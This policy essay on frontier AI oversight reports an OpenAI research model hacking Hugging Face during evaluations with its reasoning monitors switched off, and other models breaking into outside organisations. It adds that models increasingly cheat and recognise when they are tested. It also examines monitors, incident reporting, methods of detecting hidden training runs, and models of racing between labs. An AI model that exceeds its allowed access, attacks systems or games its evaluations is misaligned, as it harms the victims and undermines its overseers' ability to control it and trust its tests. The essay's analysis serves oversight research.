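More than seven weeks passed between the first observation and the response, and the victim went public before the developer had understood its own part. No outside body could have caught the problem sooner. OpenAI had the information, but it did not reach anyone who both understood it and had the authority to stop the run. The New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

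The tests also ran with weaker protection than OpenAI gives its customers. The company used software to monitor the models' written reasoning during many of its training runs, but had not switched it on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT can also reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. Lawmakers have made roughly the same choice as OpenAI, putting the best safeguards on models that are sold and leaving them off a stronger class of experiment.

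OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which software rewards successful answers. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. All of this was voluntary, and OpenAI will decide when the pause ends.

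Lawyers disagree about whether the company had to disclose the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The case for reporting is stronger than if the research model had acted alone, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on general sale, also played a smaller part in the intrusion.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the duty to report incidents is unsettled. The company filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although nobody had shown measurable harm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company filed none after another security incident, known as RubyGems. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five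 days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, but the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had got into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, says the Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The requests, which came after the intrusions, are the closest a regulator has so far come to looking inside a frontier laboratory.

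### The White House Accord

Washington's answer was an agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

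1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

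Unlike the June order, the first layer explicitly covers training. The second layer might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since a team responsible for checking the monitors could have noticed that nobody had turned them on for the most dangerous tests.

Every report in this system ultimately goes to the company's own board. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions any duty to inform a government or the public, any penalty, any outsider with the power to halt a training run, or any provision on protecting weights or algorithmic insights from theft. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Deutscher adds that the signatories already followed several of the practices.

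Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text allows that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. An auditor's findings could matter a good deal if a board took them seriously, but a board that feared falling behind could ignore them without anyone outside the company knowing.

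### What outside testers can see

The accord's third layer relies on testers who already complain that they can't do the job properly. Some told Axios that their time with a new model has shrunk from weeks to days. Several groups often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they can't run large tests in the time they have.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing result, or asks for another month, risks losing access to the next model. An auditor under the accord would face the same pressure unless someone other than the company chose the auditor or guaranteed access.

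Testing is also expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds tests, said that a hard test of hacking skill needs software flaws that nobody has published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. The models have also become harder to test, because they cheat more and increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

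More time before release would not be enough if the danger comes earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote after the Hugging Face breach that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators want to test models during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log every case in which an agent clearly defies its developers' intentions and to open the worst cases to independent investigation. That would give outsiders some knowledge of failures during training without requiring them to observe every run.

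### The case against heavier oversight

Many critics of the present arrangements also fear stricter ones. Analysts at the risk consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. OpenAI accepted the limited launch of GPT-5.6 but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

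Government oversight would set a company back, and how far depends on the stage at which the rule applies. The best closed models on sale are three months ahead of open-weight ones, so a 30-day wait before release would use up about a third of that lead. It would reduce the company's research lead much less, because staff could keep using the model while the government examines it. For the same reason, the wait would do little to slow a race towards more capable models. A rule that could halt training would slow the race more, but it would also set the company back further, especially if its foreign rivals faced no such rule.

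Weak oversight can also slow a company's research. OpenAI reported that pausing and making repairs after the breach took substantial engineering effort and significantly delayed its frontier research. An outside check in May might have been less disruptive, but an inspector might not have understood signs that OpenAI's own staff missed.

The worry about power is more persuasive, and people on both the left and the right raise it. The free-market James Madison Institute points out that if a company can't earn money from a model until the White House agrees, an administration can demand concessions. It might begin with a condition about safety and later add one about what the model may say. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives one political party early access to a new model, or who holds up one company while letting a competitor backed by the president's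 family go ahead. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico reported by PYMNTS.

These objections are strong against unpublished rules and personal discretion, but they apply less to a public statute that courts can enforce. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. OpenAI has also asked for a federal law that would build on recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A duty to report also gives officials much less leverage than a power to approve, because the company can continue its work while they read the report.

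Some people would rather wait to legislate until the technology is better understood. The EU's experience partly supports them. Its legislators wrote the AI Act around finished products, but within weeks of gaining its powers the AI Office had to deal with an incident driven mainly by a model that was never going to be a product. Tests of dangerous abilities are also unreliable enough that a pass mark written into law today might be the wrong one.

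Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare, so waiting is also a problem. Saif Khan complained that Washington began to intervene before anyone had done the preparation or hired the experts. Even without a mature science of testing, companies can keep logs, report failures and decide in advance who can stop a run. Once OpenAI had a reason to adopt a 30-minute rule, it did so within weeks.

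## Whether a large training run can be hidden

Regulators mostly learn about training runs because companies report them. If a company or government scaled up training in secret, others would have to detect the run from outside. Their chances would depend mainly on its size, because larger runs need more hardware and electricity.

### What a large run needs

A developer would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A run of that size is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second, but much of that capacity sits idle while data moves around, so 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

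The H100 is still a fair choice for the example, though it is no longer new. According to IFP, an American think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 consisted mostly of chips from the H100's generation.

Running 29,000 H100 chips would take about 40 megawatts (MW) of electricity, based on figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). An H100 server has a rated draw of 1.28 kilowatts per chip and typically uses about 80 percent of that. Efficient cooling adds roughly 30 percent. The other resources the developer needs also leave traces.

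| Input | Amount in the example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,000 | Factory, sales and customs records |
| Power | 40 MW, as much as 33,000 American homes | Grid connections and electricity meters |
| Cooling | Equipment to remove 40 MW of heat | Satellite and infrared images |
| Buildings | At least 7,000 square metres | Building permits and satellite images |
| Staff | Researchers, plus technicians for about 500 repairs | Informants, interviews and spies |
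| Money | About $900 million for the chips | Bank reports and company accounts |

The figures for buildings and repairs are scaled up from Parshall's estimates, and the cost is based on the 2025 price of H100s. Governments already look for some of this evidence for other purposes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an American bank whose report of suspicious transactions exposed an international bribery scheme.

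By the standards of late 2026 this is not an especially large run. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Wasil and colleagues, but data centres have grown much larger since then. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, that the biggest one, Colossus 2, had 946 MW for its computers alone, about 25 times the rated draw of the servers in the example. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about four days, and in 100 days it could do more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer trying to match the frontier in secret would therefore have to hide far more than 29,000 chips. A smaller secret run could still be dangerous, especially if its developer had stolen good training methods.

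### Satellites and electricity meters

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Data centres of that size usually have rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a fairly small building. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

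The 10 MW limit comes from a single open study, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit assumes that owners aren't trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that an owner who was trying could hide a facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The run in the example falls within this range.

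Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites if the utilities cooperate. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less at night. In one sample of buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1 percent had similarly steady use, so a group of chips on its own meter would stand out.

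Utilities have carried out searches like this before. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that each used about as much power as 16 chips. The utility, BC Hydro, looked for gaps between the electricity entering each part of its network and the total on customers' meters. It reduced the theft by more than 80 percent. Such searches intrude on privacy. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of households that used a lot of power, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued.

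Grid monitoring works only if inspectors can trust the meters, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. A government hiding its own project could withhold or falsify the records. Grid monitoring is therefore much better at catching a rogue company at home than at catching a rival state.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because chips come from so few places. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips (UN, 2025), and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every new chip and follow it to a registered data centre.

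Chips already in use are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Those chips could support more than 30 simultaneous runs like the one in the example, although nothing suggests that one owner holds them all.

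The poor record of American export controls gives some idea of how well a government can track chips today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China.

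Public allegations account for almost 300,000 of these chips, and the rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, with 25 percent as the middle guess. It based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI's second estimate, based on the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market and the amounts they sold, was about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the count based on diverted shipments. An earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk was 452,000. The rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent estimates, because ChinaTalk's figure and Epoch AI's market estimate both build on the same earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

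Investigators who work from trade records find only a tiny part of what these models imply. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. CNAS (2025) searched online and found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

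FDD (2026), another American think tank, describes an enforcement gap that could let the foreign subsidiaries of some Chinese companies buy controlled chips without smugglers. The Commerce Department has let firms that bought such equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. Chinese customers can also rent computing power abroad, usually legally, and Epoch AI's total excludes this.

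Reselling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so buyers may use them openly. But if the US government is as uncertain as Epoch AI, it doesn't know within a factor of five how many chips have been smuggled there. It would have trouble telling whether the chips were in ordinary commercial use, and a nervous official could assume they were in a secret project.

Future chips might help by reporting their own location. In one design, a chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that a capable state could extract the key from today's chips and fake the answers, so manufacturers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with.

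### Informants and spies

People may be the best source of evidence available now. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart consider human intelligence, including spies, leaks and interviews, highly feasible within a year.

Money encourages people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. An international AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum or legal protection.

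The more people who know about a project, the more likely one of them is to talk. If 100 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 63 percent. With 500 people it is over 99 percent. These odds are illustrative and assume that people decide independently. That may not hold in a secret state laboratory, where employees may share the same loyalties and fear of prison. The state can also try to cut them off from anyone they might tell. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial answer, since inspectors would not have to wait for an employee to find a way to contact them.

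### Many small sites

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The limit is low because the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At the assumed rate, 16 chips would take about five years to reach that total, so a single unregistered site of that size poses little danger.

Many unregistered sites working together could pose a greater risk than a single site. Developers normally put all the chips for a run in one building because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Newer methods of distributed training let separate groups of chips exchange updates less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across several continents. Frontier models are tens or hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows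 whether distributed training can work at that scale.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) extrapolated from published experiments to simulate much larger distributed runs. He found that these runs could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute, even if each site was too small to register. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research puts the hardware cost of a 10^26 FLOP run of this kind at just under $4 billion, roughly four times the cost of the chips in the example. That expense would discourage most companies but perhaps not a determined state.

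The draft treaty already forbade linking small sites in this way, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that inspectors who found one site could not easily prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI therefore added a second limit, under which owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site in a distributed run has to hold a full copy of the model, so the limit restricts the model's size and makes the run less efficient. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites, which gives inspectors more to find.

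If this proved too weak, governments could lower the registration limit again or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers both options. A lower limit would make chip tracking more intrusive, and a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

Random inspections could also uncover a hidden run. Parshall considers small sites that share a meter with a larger business, so electricity records alone would not reveal them. About 130 such sites could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two years, and about 235,000 places in the United States are large enough to host such a site. A random visit has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. Roughly 5,400 visits over the two years, or 2,700 a year, would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections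 a year. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would need more sites, each for a shorter time, so the number of visits needed each year would stay about the same.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. Parshall's estimate is about 270 inspections a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP and about 24,000 for one of 10^25. Under a more pessimistic assumption about where small sites could be, the figures are about 800 and 40,000. All four estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right place always finds the chips.

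At 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit for training, there might be only one or two sites in the whole country, so random visits would be almost useless and inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a definite ban on large runs, which set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A higher limit is easier to enforce but permits more dangerous models.

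It is hard to say what chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. In the model Parshall uses, a developer cheats if the chance of getting caught is less than gain / (gain + penalty). Inspectors therefore need a detection rate above 80 percent if the gain from a secret model is four times the penalty, and above 95 percent if it is 19 times the penalty. A government that expects advanced AI to decide its future might not be deterred by any penalty that other states could credibly threaten.

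### Checking declared data centres

A large run may be easiest to hide in a known data centre. The run in the example takes about 70 million chip-hours. At 1.28 kilowatts per chip, 946 MW would power roughly 740,000 H100s, which provide about 6.5 billion chip-hours a year. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of that time, the remaining 1 percent would be almost enough for the entire run. Satellite images would not reveal the hidden run, because the building looks the same whatever its chips are doing.

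*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed scheme for dealing with this. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declared work happened as described, that its models pass the required tests, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that no secret data centres exist. The scheme has six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. The layers are largely independent, so an error in one need not affect the rest.

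| Layer | What it provides | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record, kept by the chip, of the work it has done | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against states |
| Network taps | A copy of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use, combined with repeating some of the declared work | Needs research, sensors and trusted computers |
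| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Answers that inspectors can compare for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Agencies already do this |

Only the three technical layers could account for nearly all of a data centre's chip-hours, and none of them is ready. Power meters, for example, might detect training because it produces a different rhythm of power use from ordinary use of a model, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of a machine's declared capacity when the operator is trying to deceive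 inspectors. Allowing inspectors to repeat the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced this to about 6 percent in the best case. At a site as large as Colossus 2, that would still leave room for several runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Inspectors who checked a developer's work by repeating it previously had to accept approximate matches, because two machines running the same model may give slightly different results. A cheat could exploit that tolerance. A 2026 MIRI paper showed that most of these differences come from how the developer has set up its hardware and software. Inspectors who know the setup can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different chips. This result applies only to running finished models, and extending it to a whole training run would take much more work.

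Limiting the connections between chips would be simpler. A group of chips with a slow outside connection can still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but it can't efficiently take part in a large distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart think data centres could introduce such limits with minor changes to existing equipment, provided inspectors had physical access.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras almost at once. Scher and Thiergart expect most other methods to take years of research. One of the quicker methods to develop is a secure processor attached to each chip to check its work, and they think engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years.

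Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which distributed training works well, algorithms improve quickly, and states use AI for secret work that inspectors must check without learning the secrets. This makes their positive conclusion more convincing, though much of the equipment it depends on does not yet exist.

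### How quickly the hardware shrinks

Five years is a long time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. Parshall assumes that better algorithms currently cut the computing needed about threefold each year. Scher and Thiergart add that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If both trends continue, the power needed for a given result will fall almost fivefold a year. The 40 MW run in the example would need only 10 MW, the limit for reliable detection by satellite, after about 11 months, and less than 2 MW after two years.

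Training runs for the most capable models will probably remain hard to hide, since developers use efficiency gains to train larger models. But sites that nobody can find could become able to train a model with a fixed dangerous capability, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Registration thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improved, which would require more and more ordinary computer owners to register.

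Limits on research could slow this down. If an agreement held algorithmic progress to 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes, and chips stopped improving, the fall from 40 MW to 10 MW would take about three and a half years. Inspectors would then have to check research as well as computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to do so, including automated code reviews that involve a human inspector only when necessary.

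Progress also affects how long a secret run is worth continuing, because a run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. In the model Parshall uses, the longest sensible run, in years, is one divided by the combined annual growth rates of hardware, algorithms and spending. That is about four and a half months at current rates. It would be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three, so inspectors have more time to find a secret project if research has slowed everywhere.

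*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that if two countries pause AI development but keep building data centres for other uses, both need closer monitoring as the pause goes on. If one of them secretly resumes development, the chips it has added will bring it to the frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond.

### Whether monitoring deepens distrust

Closer monitoring also gives away more secrets, as Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* about an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. Records detailed enough to show that a run stayed within the rules could also reveal which sites do military work, how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, and how a laboratory organises its training. A state that worries about this will hand over less. Its rival is then less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first state more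 worried.

AI tools help inspectors find violations, but also help spies draw conclusions from harmless-looking data, including data collected years earlier. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

Several designs try to let inspectors get answers without seeing the secrets behind them. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware both sides have checked. It would run agreed tests on secret models or training records and release only the result. A MIRI design would put a device on every cable entering or leaving a facility. The device would store a digital fingerprint of the data passing through, and inspectors would never see the data itself. Inspectors could later ask the owner to send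 a sample again and confirm that the fingerprint matches.

In theory, these designs meet much of the objection. No one can learn anything useful about a file's contents from its fingerprint, although the timing and amount of traffic might still reveal a laboratory's schedule. The devices would also give spies a new target inside the buildings that developers most need to protect from theft. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check exactly what inspectors collected and kept, but considers it unproven that any system can guarantee this against a hostile state. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the two sides would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

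The objection is weaker outside the data centre. Satellite images and a register of chips show roughly how much computing power a country has, which its rivals already try to estimate. A visit to a small site whose owner claims to have no AI chips needn't expose AI secrets. States could begin with these methods and test the more intrusive ones together before relying on them. But counting chips can't show what a declared data centre is training, and the largest developers have the most room to hide a run there.

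Even a perfectly private system would not persuade every government to take part. Daley points out that the front-runner has little reason to give its rivals early warning if it believes that a big enough lead will be permanent.

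## Why competitors trade safety for speed

A front-runner that expects a big lead to be permanent may take a lot of risk to get it, and its rivals may take even more to prevent that. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races. These models can't predict how dangerous the real race is, because they depend on quantities nobody can measure well, such as how much one company fears another's success. But they help identify what makes competitors careless and which common beliefs about racing hold only under special conditions.

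The mildest form of the problem is the commercial pressure that also discourages spending on security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

Supporters of an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, often see it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest because haste raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race as well. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

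### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

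Only the winning team's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead. A team doesn't care who wins safely when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

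Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They do this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's.

The last case is the easiest to work through with two teams. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. If it does so by a hair, its AI works with a probability of about s − D, and that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore undercut the leader if

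s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level up to D/e and still win. A level of 1 means taking every precaution, so the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and D/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes no risk. A smaller lead makes disaster more likely. If the follower cuts the lead to 0.1, for example by stealing the leader's methods, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 rises to 90 percent. The follower never wins in these examples, and the leader cuts safety only because the follower could otherwise overtake it.

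When the teams know nothing about capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is about εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

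A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams choose higher safety levels because they are probably ahead.

The table shows the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice the full range of safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
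|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, ignorance about capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety. A team that knows it is far ahead has less, but on average this doesn't make up for the added danger in close races. Making all capabilities public isn't always the most dangerous case, however. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when all capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

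Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

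Real developers watch one another for years and can speed up or slow down, rather than making a single choice and waiting for the result. Later models account for some of this behavior, and they change several of the 2013 model's conclusions.

### Three laboratories and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) describes a race among three laboratories during a "takeoff period". The period begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the starting scenario, each laboratory devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Gan holds the safety share at 5 percent, so a laboratory decides only how much compute to move between capability research and customers.

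Cutting the share of compute used for research slows a laboratory only modestly. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Under these assumptions, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff from 18 to about 22 months.

The danger at any moment, which Gan calls the hazard, comes partly from having a model of a given capability in use and partly from the jump to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both, multiplying the hazard by e^(−S), where S is the stock of that knowledge. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay gives researchers time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

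A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every laboratory keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times that value. A laboratory that arrives a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive at the same time.

Two things push each laboratory to go faster than the three would choose together. The first is the hazard externality, which arises because a laboratory's research endangers all three but it counts only its own loss. The second is the contest for the prize. A laboratory that gains a month raises its own chance of winning by lowering its rivals', but the industry gains nothing because one of the three would win the prize anyway.

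Gan measures both by asking how much safety an extra month must buy before a laboratory will wait. Under a common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate r. For a racing laboratory the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. A racing laboratory therefore rejects many delays that all three would welcome if they could decide together.

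| Scenario | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
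| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The best common rule comes close to stopping capability research. Progress continues mainly because the laboratories' stock of chips keeps growing.

One laboratory acting alone can't reduce the risk as much as a common rule would. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57 percent. That is roughly a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. The world would still benefit greatly, but the laboratory would give up most of its chance of winning the prize.

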